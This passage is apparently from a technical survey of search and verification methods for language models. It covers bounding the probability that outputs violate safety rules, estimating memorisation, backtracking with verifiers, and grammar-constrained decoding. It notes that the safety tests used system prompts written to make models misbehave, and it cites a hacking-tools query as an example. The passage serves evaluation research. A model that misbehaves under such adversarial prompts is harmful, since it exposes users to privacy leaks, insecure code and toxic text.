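All these guarantees require that scores never rise along a path. Many translation systems add a reward for length, which breaks that condition. To still return the same answer as beam search, Meister and colleagues change when the search stops. It may stop only when its best complete output scores at least as high as every prefix in the queue plus the most that prefix could still gain. With a reward of β per token, that maximum gain is β times the number of tokens left before the length limit.

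### From the best output to the chance of acceptance

BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, instead uses the same best-first search to bound the total probability of all accepted outputs, which is the value of the empty prefix, V(start). Adding up every output is infeasible, but a partial search already limits what the total can be.

BEAVER stores what it has explored in a token trie, a tree in which each branch is a token and each node a prefix with its probability. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Every tip is an accepted output, a rejected output or something unresolved, meaning an unfinished prefix or an output that still awaits its verdict. Together, the tips always hold a total probability of 1. This gives two bounds:

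lower bound = total probability of the accepted outputs

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the rejected outputs

The lower bound counts everything unresolved as rejected by the verifier, and the upper bound counts it as accepted. On the small tree, the bounds stay at 0 and 1 through the three forward passes, because splitting a prefix into its extensions doesn't resolve any of them. Rejecting "B stop" lowers the upper bound to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, and accepting "A stop" raises the lower bound to 0.33. The remaining gap of 0.31 is the total probability of the two unresolved prefixes, A C and B D.

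The bounds are sound, meaning the true value always lies between them, no matter how early the search stops. They are also deterministic, unlike an estimate from samples.

A model's vocabulary can have about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER doesn't store every extension. In the experiments it kept at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and added the probability of the rest to the upper bound, as if the verifier would accept all of it. This keeps the bounds sound but widens the gap between them a little. The discarded probability averaged about 2 percent on the two harder tasks.

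If later text cannot undo a violation, BEAVER can check prefixes and reject a whole branch when its prefix breaks the rule. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up model that writes shell commands, under a rule against deleting files or changing permissions. Judging only complete outputs gives a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91 after eight forward passes. Rejecting a forbidden command as soon as it appears takes three fewer passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

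### The fewest forward passes for a given tolerance

BEAVER's search ends when every unresolved item has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance the user sets. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no procedure that starts from an empty tree and extends one prefix per forward pass can meet this condition in fewer passes.

No procedure can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER, because any procedure must extend every unfinished prefix with a probability above ε, and BEAVER extends only those. It never has to go through a prefix at or below ε to reach one above ε, since a prefix is never more probable than the shorter ones it grew from. On the small tree with a tolerance of 0.3, the start, A and B are the only unfinished prefixes with a probability above 0.3, so the minimum is three passes.

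The theorem also applies when the search runs out of budget. After any number of passes, the most probable prefix BEAVER has not extended is no more probable than the one any other procedure would leave after the same number of passes.

But sometimes the user only needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the model passes the check at least 90 percent of the time, rather than bounds within a set tolerance. On the small tree, a search that happened to extend B before A would reject "B stop" after two passes, and the upper bound of 0.64 would show that the answer is no. BEAVER needs three passes because it ranks prefixes by probability alone and can't aim for likely violations. The theorem shows that BEAVER is the fastest way to resolve every prefix above a certain probability, but another search order may answer a yes-or-no question sooner.

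### Tests on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

- Privacy: the model completes a person's email address, in at most 16 tokens. The verifier rejects any answer containing one of 3,294 addresses from a leaked company archive.
- Secure code: the model continues a C or C++ program, in at most 32 tokens. The verifier rejects code that matches a list of insecure patterns.
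- Toxicity: the model finishes a provocative sentence, in at most 32 tokens. The verifier rejects the answer if a classifier called Detoxify gives any part of it, read from the beginning, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

A prompt counted as risky if the upper bound on the model's pass rate was below 90 percent, as safe if the lower bound was at least 90 percent, and as undecided otherwise. Each cell gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

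| Model | Privacy | Secure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 6 percent of prompts stayed undecided on privacy, 21 percent on toxicity and 46 percent on secure code. A larger budget of forward passes would have helped only some of them. On secure code, 126 of the 1,500 runs used all 2,500 of their forward passes. Most of the undecided prompts had reached the tolerance of 0.001 but still had too much probability spread over small unresolved pieces.

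Every prompt came with a system prompt written to make the model misbehave, so the high numbers of risky prompts do not describe everyday use. The 300 prompts were a random sample from a larger set of such prompts, so the result can be generalized to that set with ordinary statistics. With 95 percent confidence, at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts in the full set are risky for each of the five models. This estimate is conservative because it counts undecided prompts as not risky.

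### Comparison with sampling

As a baseline, Wadhwa and colleagues used a sampling verifier that also gives bounds with no statistical error. It draws complete outputs and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total, so repeated draws don't tighten the bounds. On the small tree, it would need 4.4 draws on average to see both "A stop" and "B stop", and each draw takes at least two forward passes. BEAVER finds both in three passes.

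With the same budget, BEAVER showed 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as sampling did on toxicity, and 1.2 times as many on secure code. Sampling also used 4.4 times as many forward passes on toxicity and 1.5 times as many on secure code. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same results because most of the probability lay on a few short addresses that sampling soon found. Sampling still needed 13 times as many passes there, mainly because it kept drawing the same addresses.

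Search order probably explains little of the large difference on toxicity. When Wadhwa and colleagues made BEAVER pick prefixes at random, in proportion to their probability, the number of risky prompts changed by at most two, although the search took up to 2.4 times as many forward passes. A more likely explanation is that BEAVER rejects a toxic prefix together with everything that could follow it, while the sampling verifier counts only the one full output it drew.

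A user who can accept a tiny chance of error can instead draw samples and count violations, which takes less computation. If a model broke the rule at most 10 percent of the time, 7 or more violations in 10 draws would occur only about once in 110,000 tries. Ten draws of 32 tokens take at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER averaged 538 per prompt on toxicity. After 29 accepted draws in a row, the user can be 95 percent confident that the model passes at least 90 percent of the time. BEAVER adds a bound that doesn't depend on chance, so two people who check the same model should get nearly the same answer.

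### The cost of longer outputs

The 32-token limit is hard to raise. If every token has probability 0.9, an output's probability falls below a tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens, so the search stops extending even text this predictable. Reaching 500 tokens would require a tolerance of about 10⁻²³.

For Qwen3-4B, each tenfold reduction in the tolerance multiplied the number of forward passes by five to seven. On secure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average from 219 passes to 6,126 and cut undecided prompts from 176 to 99. Most of the newly decided prompts were safe.

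When the verifier can reject prefixes, safe behaviour is harder to prove than a violation, because a single bad word can settle a whole branch while an acceptable answer counts only once it is complete. The many possible wordings that gave translation models a poor mode also make safety harder to prove. In a separate test, Wadhwa and colleagues let a reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, write out its reasoning on toxic requests and then bounded the probability that its final answer would pass. In 301 cases the reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove only one of the resulting answers safe, because a refusal can be worded in many ways and each was too improbable to resolve.

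### What the bounds depend on

The bounds are only as meaningful as the verifier. The secure-code check matches patterns in the text, so it can flag harmless code and miss a flaw that fits no pattern. The privacy check can't distinguish an address the model remembered from one it guessed from the person's name. In an earlier toxicity test with 318 prompts, raising Detoxify's cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, and both counts were correct for their cut-offs.

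A verifier can also pass an output because the output is incomplete. When the reasoning model drafted code that passed the security check, BEAVER showed the final answer to be risky in 80 of 164 cases. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped before the dangerous line, not because the model had a safe plan and later abandoned it. The length limit has a similar effect on all three tasks, since a violation in the 33rd token would go unnoticed.

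The main results also hold only at temperature 1. A lower temperature changes the probability of every output, so the bounds do not carry over. The method works with any fixed setting, and Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the secure-code test on Qwen3-4B with other settings. At temperature 0.7, with only the most probable tokens allowed at each step, undecided prompts fell from 144 to 9 and safe prompts rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky prompts hardly changed. Under greedy decoding, which produces only one output per prompt, no prompt stayed undecided and 85 were risky. A company that serves a model at one fixed setting can therefore get a clearer answer with less computation, but that answer does not cover the other settings people could use if they can download the model and run it themselves.

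### Lower bounds on rare violations

A model that breaks the rule once in every eleven attempts can still meet a threshold of 90 percent. For much rarer violations, showing that the probability isn't zero may be enough. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches the same kind of tree but adds up only the probabilities of violations. The sum over any part of the tree is a valid lower bound on their total probability, however the search chose that part. The search can therefore use a rough guide, which compares the network's internal activity with its activity on known harmful and harmless answers.

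In one test, they asked Llama 3.2 3B which Python packages could help someone hack into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The verifier flagged any answer that named one of three packages. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no flagged answers, which put the rate of flagged answers between 0 and 9.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. At temperature 1, with 20 tokens allowed at each step, the guided search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 100 million. The upper limit is still about two million times the lower one, so the true rate is very uncertain. One flagged answer warned that such hacking is illegal and then named Scapy as a package for "network-related tasks", which again shows how much the bounds depend on what the verifier flags.

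A lower bound on violations can show that a model is risky, but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own version of the method on Gemma-3-12B with 50 toxicity prompts and a budget matched to BEAVER's. It showed 20 of the prompts to be risky, while BEAVER showed 47.

### Finding memorised text with beam search

A lower bound is also useful for finding out whether a model has memorised its training data, which may be private or under copyright. Researchers give the model a passage from the data and measure how likely it is to continue with the original text. One forward pass over the known text gives the probability of every token, and so of an exact copy. But a copy with a changed comma matters just as much, and there are too many near-copies to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ in at most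 two tokens.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) uses beam search to find high-probability near-copies of a text. At each step, the search considers only the 40 most probable tokens after each prefix, with probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and keeps the best 20 prefixes. After 50 tokens, it returns up to 800 continuations. The verifier accepts those within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The sum of their probabilities is the estimated extraction risk.

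The estimate is a lower bound because each probability in the sum is exact and any near-copy the search missed could only add to the total. The search can miss a great deal, since a near-copy with an improbable beginning drops out of the beam even if the rest of it is almost certain to follow. In the small tree, a beam of width 1 drops B at the first step, so it gives a lower bound of 0 for "B stop", which the model produces 36 percent of the time. A bound of 0 is therefore no evidence that the model hasn't memorised a passage.

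Memorised text suits a narrow beam, though. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if the model reproduces it at least once in a thousand attempts. For a single 50-token continuation to be that probable, its tokens need a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87, and at most nine of them can differ from the model's first choice. Such a continuation ranks near the top at almost every step, so it will usually survive in the beam. The search is more likely to fail when the total probability is spread over many near-copies that are each improbable.

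The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, while a reliable estimate by sampling can require about 100,000. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the lower bound was 89 percent of an estimate based on 10,000 samples per run.

The beam search was tested on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. It showed that 2.57 percent could be extracted with up to five edits, compared with 1.42 percent as exact copies. The rate was close to zero for articles written after the model's training data ended, so the extracted passages were not simply text that any good model could predict.

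For *The Great Gatsby* and the largest Llama 2 model, allowing near-copies added 1,606 passages that exact matching would have missed. The model could not have produced four in five of these word for word under the 40-token limit. One near-copy differed from the original only by a space after a dash, and the model produced it 78 percent of the time.

Cooper and colleagues also tested a version that drops a prefix once it can no longer end within five edits of the original, which leaves more room in the beam for the others. Like BEAVER, this version can also give an upper bound, by adding to the lower bound the probability of every viable prefix that the beam dropped for lack of room. But a beam of 20 drops so many viable prefixes that the upper bound is often too loose to be useful, and Cooper and colleagues report only the lower bound.

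## Generating valid strings with an exact prefix verifier

When any valid output will do, the main measure of a search is how many times it must run the language model to find one. Botta and colleagues compare this number with and without a prefix verifier, which judges unfinished outputs. The verifier can save an enormous number of runs, but an exact one may be as hard to build as the original problem is to solve.

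### The task and its cost

The task is defined by a vocabulary, a set of valid strings and a language model. The algorithm must return a valid string to which the model gives a probability above zero, or report failure if no such string exists. It may send the model any prefix, and the model returns one token sampled from its next-token probabilities. Each exchange is a query, and an algorithm's query complexity is the average number of queries it makes before it finishes. The verifier's computation does not count toward query complexity.

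Each query produces one token, and many commercial providers charge by the token, so the number of queries tracks cost. It predicts waiting time less well, because a chip can generate many outputs in parallel.

### A string that only the model can reveal

Suppose a string of D bits is valid if it contains an even number of 1s. The model generates the first D − 1 bits by fair coin flips, then adds a last bit that makes the number of 1s odd, unless the first D − 1 bits match one secret string, in which case the last bit makes the number even. With D = 4 and the secret 101, the model turns 101 into 1010, which is valid, but turns 100 into 1000 and 110 into 1101, which are not. An algorithm could write 0000 without querying the model, but this does not count as a solution because the model never produces that string.

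The algorithm therefore has to find the secret. Queries on short prefixes return random bits whatever the secret is, and a query on a wrong prefix of D − 1 bits rules out only that prefix. Botta and colleagues state that the search takes at least 2^(D−1) queries, one for each possible secret. That is the worst case for a search in a fixed order. A search in random order needs about half as many on average, which for D = 20 is about 262,000 instead of 524,288. In both cases, the number of queries grows exponentially with D.

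A prefix verifier does not help here because, under the paper's definition, it checks only the rule, not the model's probabilities. Any unfinished string can still be completed so that it has an even number of 1s, so the verifier accepts every prefix. A verifier that also checked whether the model could still reach a valid string would reveal the secret one bit at a time.

The construction also needs some tokens to have a probability of exactly zero. A neural model gives every token some probability unless the sampling settings cut off the least likely ones, so 0000 would normally count as a solution. Botta and colleagues still consider the obstacle plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on long, unusual strings, and learning how they behave there may take many queries.

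The search would take far less computation if shorter prefixes gave information about the right next token. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) studies a secret string along which the model gives the right token a slightly higher probability than the others at every step. After one wrong token, all tokens become equally likely. An algorithm that can only draw complete outputs must keep drawing until one happens to follow the secret string almost to the end. An algorithm that can return to a prefix samples the next token there a few dozen times, keeps the most frequent one and repeats this for the following token.

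By Rege's formulas, recovering a 100-bit secret with 95 percent probability takes about 6,100 single-token samples if the right bit is 75 percent likely at each step. With only complete outputs, even distinguishing reliably between two secrets that differ in the last bit would take at least 780 billion samples. Neither method uses a verifier, so the entire reduction in samples comes from being able to keep a good prefix.

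### A string that is easy to check but hard to find

The secret string is hard to find because the model is unknown. Botta and colleagues also show that generation can be hard even when the model is as simple as a series of coin flips. They use the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose weights from a list that add up exactly to a target. A string of bits can record the choice, with 1 for each weight taken. If the weights are 3, 5, 9 and 14 and the target is 17, the valid strings are 1001 (3 + 14) and 1110 (3 + 5 + 9).

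Checking a string takes a few additions, but an algorithm that could always generate a valid string quickly would solve the knapsack problem. That problem is NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. The hard cases involve very large numbers. When the weights are small, a standard method solves the problem quickly by recording which sums are reachable.

The hardness in this proof comes from the rule, since the model is trivial. Pachet and Roy prove that the problem can be just as hard with a trivial rule if the model is complicated. Their model tests random bits against a logical formula, and requiring a certain output length makes it NP-hard even to decide whether a valid output exists.

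### Token-by-token rejection

Token-by-token rejection redraws each token until an exact prefix verifier accepts the prefix that includes it. Botta and colleagues compare this method with ordinary rejection sampling on a task where the only valid string is D zeros and the model picks each bit by a fair coin flip.

Ordinary rejection sampling needs 2^D attempts on average to produce the right string, and each attempt takes D queries, so the average total is 2^D × D queries. With token-by-token rejection, the verifier rejects a 1 as soon as it appears, so each position takes two draws on average and the whole string takes 2D queries. For D = 20, the totals are about 21 million and 40. For D = 30, they are about 32 billion and 60.

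Real systems can do slightly better than 2D, because one run of the network gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, set a rejected token's probability to zero and draw again from the rest without rerunning the network. The 20-bit example would then take 20 runs.

The huge gap is due more to the verifier than to the search. With an exact prefix verifier, the string of zeros could be generated without a model, by checking both possible bits at each position. Realistic tasks need the model to choose among many valid strings, but token-by-token rejection gives those strings the wrong probabilities.

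Prefix information also saves work in practice. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* tested samplers on fuzzing, which means generating inputs that might crash a program. In some cases, a sampler that only avoided repeating its earlier invalid outputs still rejected over 99 percent of its draws after 1,000 samples. The paper's method also ruled out other prefixes that could not lead to a valid input, and its rejection rate fell to between 70 and 95 percent after 100 samples.

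### Why exact prefix verifiers are rare

In the knapsack example, both valid strings begin with 1. An exact prefix verifier must therefore reject 0 as the first bit, which requires determining that no selection from 5, 9 and 14 adds up to 17. This is another knapsack problem with one fewer weight. Generation needs few queries because the verifier does the hard computation, which the query count doesn't include.

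The same thing happens whenever a model writes a problem followed by its solution. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, consider a verifier that quickly checks the finished text. A prefix verifier given only the problem would have to decide whether a solution exists. Kim and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, in some cases no model with fast next-token predictions can match the target distribution exactly.

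Training a bigger model does not solve this problem in general. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, had already shown that a distribution can make whole strings easy to score but next-token probabilities NP-hard even to approximate. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, a model that captured such a distribution would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

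For computer programs, the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that this can happen even when every finished program is easy to check. Their system represents all possible completions of a prefix as one compact structure, then removes those that break the rules. In their example, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and has written "1+2". The system forbids "+" as the next token because it would make 2, an even number, one of the numbers in the sum. It allows another "2" because the model could continue to "1+221". For harder rules, users supply functions that may remove invalid programs only approximately.

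An ordinary type checker tests whether a program uses numbers, text and other kinds of data consistently. It cannot serve as a prefix verifier because it is designed for finished programs. Suppose `num` is a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` requires text. A type checker would report an error, but the model can still correctly complete the call as `parseInt(num.toString())`. Mündler and colleagues built a prefix verifier for part of the TypeScript language that searches for a chain of operations leading from the current type to the required one. Such chains can go on forever, so the verifier skips very complicated types. As a result, it may reject a prefix that has a valid completion, but it should never accept one that has none.

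Even with this cautious substitute, Mündler and colleagues reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 75 and 56 percent on two sets of programming problems. A perfect check of syntax alone would have reduced it by 9 and 5 percent. *AGDecode* (2026) instead translates an unfinished program into logical clauses and uses an automatic solver to decide whether some completion obeys the rules.

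### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

Where no exact prefix verifier is available, developers can train an approximate one, but token-by-token rejection cannot recover if the verifier accepts a wrong token. It redraws only the latest token, and no continuation of an invalid prefix is valid. In the task with D zeros, suppose the verifier wrongly accepts a 1 once in every hundred times it sees one. The search would then accept a 1 in about 18 percent of runs for D = 20 and 98 percent for D = 384.

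Botta and colleagues therefore let the search erase several tokens at once. Their algorithm takes a prompt, a maximum length D, the number of times it may backtrack, Q, and the number of tokens to erase each time, B. It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Stop if the output has D tokens or contains the end-of-sequence token.
3. Otherwise, sample one token from the model and append it.
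4. If Q is above zero and the verifier rejects the result, erase the last B tokens and lower Q by one. Then refill the B positions one by one, always with the model's most probable token.
5. Return to step 2.

The refill is greedy because unusual prefixes seem to cause many of the model's mistakes, and the most probable tokens lead back to more familiar text. Each backtrack uses B extra queries, so the algorithm makes at most D + Q × B queries. Once Q reaches zero, the model finishes the output without the verifier. The algorithm therefore always stops, but it doesn't guarantee a valid output.

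A wrong rejection wastes one of the Q chances, and in other settings it can do more harm. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives an example in which the generator reacts to rejections. If the verifier rejects a correct step, the generator proposes the same wrong step forever, and the search must either accept it or answer "I don't know". Botta and colleagues leave imperfect verifiers as an open question. Rohatgi and colleagues later proved that a method with random backtracking can tolerate some verifier errors.

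### Matching brackets

Botta and colleagues first tested backtracking on strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which every bracket must close in the right order. They trained a small transformer on strings of mostly round brackets, then had it complete prompts of 25 to 31 tokens that were mostly square brackets. Wherever it made a mistake, they kept the text up to that point as an "error-inducing prefix".

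They then forced a single backtrack at these prefixes, without any verifier, and let the model continue by sampling.

| Tokens erased | Share completed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.331 |
| 1 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.438 |
| 4 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.790 |

Greedy decoding with nothing erased scored 0.334, so random sampling did not cause the errors. Redrawing one token also barely helped, which suggests that the errors began earlier in the string. But the prompts filled at least 25 of the 32 positions, so erasing eight tokens always removed part of the original prompt. Some of the gain from erasing eight tokens may have come from replacing a difficult prompt with an easier one.

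In real use, something has to decide when to backtrack. Botta and colleagues trained a very small verifier, a single linear layer that reads the language model's internal activity, on 792 correct and incorrect strings. It classified 93 percent of held-out strings correctly. With this verifier in charge, the shares completed correctly from error-inducing prefixes were:

| Backtracks allowed (Q) | 2 tokens erased | 4 tokens erased | 6 tokens erased |
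|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.762 | 0.921 |

These prefixes were chosen because the model had failed on them, so a fairer test used 10,000 new prompts with mostly square brackets. When the model sampled from all tokens, four backtracks of four tokens reduced the average number of errors from 462 to 200. With nucleus sampling, which here kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 90 percent of the probability, the average fell from 240 to 179.

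That last result depended on the greedy refill. When Botta and colleagues let the model sample the erased positions instead, it made 246 errors, about as many as with no verifier. They also examined 225 of the remaining mistakes, and in each one the algorithm had used up all its backtracks.

### Writing Python tests

The more realistic experiment used CodeLlama, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a Python function that adds an item to the end of a list and asked for eight test cases. The score was the number of distinct, correct tests divided by the 800 requested, so duplicates did not raise it. The trained verifier triggered a backtrack only when it estimated a less than 10 percent chance that the text was correct.

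| Method | Score ± standard error | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 ± 0.011 | 39,443 |
| Best of 2 candidates for each line | 0.684 ± 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Nucleus sampling, no verifier | 0.660 ± 0.042 | 38,231 |
| Best of 4 candidates for each line | 0.623 ± 0.036 | 65,496 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each line | 0.559 ± 0.038 | 122,933 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.013 ± 0.000 | 38,400 |

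Backtracking scored highest, but its lead over nucleus sampling is only about 1.2 standard errors, and its lead over the best of two candidates is even smaller. The evidence for backtracking is stronger at looser sampling settings. With all tokens allowed and a temperature of 1.2, it raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440.

Choosing each line from more candidates tripled the computation and made the results worse, much as wider beams did in translation. Botta and colleagues do not explain the decline, but it may have occurred because the verifier kept selecting similar lines, which the score counts only once.

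A verifier that returned random numbers scored 0.663, no better than using no verifier, so backtracking at arbitrary points was not enough. An exact, rule-based verifier scored 0.719, hardly more than the trained one. Botta and colleagues infer that CodeLlama itself was limiting the score. Erasing ten tokens at a time instead of four lowered the score to 0.622, perhaps because rewriting more text gave the model more chances to make new mistakes.

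### Unfamiliar prompts

A trained verifier may fail on text unlike its training data. The bracket experiment tests this only weakly, because the new prompts were unusual for the language model but resembled those used to train the verifier. For Python, Botta and colleagues replaced the meaningless function names in the ordinary prompts, such as `knk`, with misleading names such as `add` or `exp` for the same list function.

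Nucleus sampling alone fell from 0.660 to 0.606 on these prompts, while backtracking with the trained verifier barely changed, at 0.710. The gap of 0.104 is a little over two standard errors, so the verifier's benefit is clearer here than on the ordinary prompts. But the test covered only ten hand-picked names for a single function, so it is weak evidence of how the verifier would perform on a different programming task.

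## Forcing output to follow a grammar

A grammar can precisely specify the syntax rules that program code, database queries and data files must follow. Exact prefix verifiers are rare, but a parser can serve as one for a grammar. Grammar-constrained decoding uses the parser to keep a language model's output valid with little overhead. It also changes the probabilities of the valid outputs, sometimes drastically.

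### Masking invalid tokens

At each step, the decoder does the following:

1. It runs the network, which gives every token a probability.
2. It asks the parser which tokens leave a prefix that can still become a valid string.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and rescales the rest to add up to 1.
4. It samples a token from the result.

The parser allows the end-of-sequence token only when the text so far is a complete valid string. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every output ending with this token is therefore valid. Masking gives the same probabilities as token-by-token rejection, but without redraws.

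The guarantee holds only if generation finishes and the parser interprets the model's tokens correctly. A grammar for nested lists always allows another opening bracket, so an output can reach the length limit with brackets still open. Tokens also rarely match the units of the grammar. In a language with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`, the model may write `b`, then `v`, then the rest. After `bv` the parser has no complete operator yet, so the decoder has to track which operators remain possible. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a way to match tokens to the grammar before generation starts that is about 18 times faster than existing tools.

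### How 1/17 becomes 1/2

Suppose valid strings have five bits, and a string that starts with 0 may continue only with 0. There are 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. If the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every position, all 17 are equally likely, so the target distribution gives each a probability of 1/17.

Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both bits are allowed at the first step, so the decoder picks 0 half the time, and after that only 00000 is possible. The other 16 strings each have a probability of 1/32.

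The error arises because masking checks only whether a valid completion exists, which amounts to giving both prefixes a value of 1. After a first 0, the model would complete a valid string with probability 1/16, so V(0) = 1/16. After a first 1, every continuation is valid, so V(1) = 1. The correct odds of a first 0 to a first 1 are therefore 1 to 16.

For whole outputs, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, trace the distortion to the probability that masking removes along the way. If the allowed share is the total probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at a step, then:

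masked probability = p(output) / (allowed share at step 1 × allowed share at step 2 × …)

For 00000, the allowed shares are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and their product is 1/16. Dividing 1/32 by 1/16 gives 1/2. For the other strings, every share is 1, so their probabilities don't change. Masking therefore favours the outputs for which it removes the most probability along the way.

The grammar comes from *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on the language model Mixtral. The prompt asked for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, about 90 percent of Mixtral's strings ended in 1, though many had the wrong length. The mask reduced the share ending in 1 to 30 percent, because the decoder often started with 0 and then had to write 00000.

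### Valid code that the model would not have written

Li and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary programming. They asked a model to complete a call that computes the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57 percent, was `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has. Its second choice, with 19 percent, was the correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`. Masking most often produced `matrix_power`, a different operation, to which the model had given 0.2 percent. The decoder had accepted `matrix_` because some valid names begin that way, and when it then had to forbid `rank`, it could not go back and choose `linalg`.

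To measure the effect, Li and colleagues compared masking with their own method, AdapTrack, which uses the same mask but can change earlier tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5 Coder 7B solved with greedy decoding.

| Task | No mask | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling 419 old functions under their new names | 7.2 | 18.4 | 54.9 |
| Completing such calls in 1,000 real files | 21.7 | 35.6 | 49.3 |
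| HumanEval programming problems | 65.4 | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| MBPP programming problems | 66.9 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

The first task was designed to trigger the problem. The model tends to prefer a function's old name, and masking lets it start writing that name whenever a valid name begins the same way. On general programming problems, masking still lowers scores by a substantial 4 to 5 points.

Masking can also distort the distribution of structured data. In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings each. The total variation distance between the distribution produced by masking and the target distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

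Even with this distortion, an exact mask never makes sampling a correct program less likely than it would be with no mask. The allowed shares are never above 1, so dividing by them can't lower the probability of any valid output, and every correct program is valid. However, the mask may raise the chance of a correct program much less than sampling from the target distribution would.

When masked sampling scores below unmasked sampling, something else must be wrong. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested Mündler and colleagues' TypeScript type checker on six models. On HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of problems without the mask and 72.3 percent with it. The other five models also did worse with the mask.

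Biagiola and colleagues blame the loss on a mask that rejects valid programs. For example, it doesn't let code refer to something the program defines later. A model that would otherwise write such code has to continue with tokens to which it assigns low probability, and may then produce rambling output until it reaches the time or token limit. Qwen2.5 32B reached one of these limits in 3.5 percent of masked runs and almost never in unmasked runs. Since the loss was 10 points, many of the masked runs that finished must also have gone wrong.

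Another experiment, with syntax masks, supports this explanation. A mask that accepted every valid program raised the number of solved problems by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter model. Masks that rejected some valid programs lowered that number by up to 97 percent.

### Sampling from the target distribution

Rejection sampling without a mask adds no distortion, but it takes 1/V(start) draws on average, which can be a very large number. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the SQLite database that had to follow a strict grammar. Only 2 of 500 unmasked scripts were valid, or about one in every 250 draws.

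Rejection can also correct the distortion from masking. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder that keeps each masked output with a probability equal to the product of its allowed shares. It keeps 00000 one time in 16 and always keeps the other strings, which exactly undoes the distortion. This takes as many draws as ordinary rejection sampling, because the average chance of keeping a masked output is again V(start), but every draw is valid. After a set number of rejections, the method draws a fresh batch and picks one output by weight, so it always returns a valid output.

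**Adaptive reweighting.** Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses its earlier outputs to improve its estimates. It starts as plain masking, with an estimated value of 1 for every prefix that can still become valid. After each output, it works backwards along the tokens and lowers the estimates by the probability that the mask removed. Once it has produced 00000, its estimate of V(0) falls to the correct value, 1/16, and later outputs start with 0 only one time in 17.

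The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them with enough samples. But the first output is as distorted as under masking, and later ones can be worse. Suppose the grammar accepts only 00000 and 11111. Masking correctly gives each a probability of 1/2. After ASAp produces 00000, it lowers its estimate for 0 to 1/16 but leaves its estimate for 1 at 1, so it produces 11111 next with probability 16/17.

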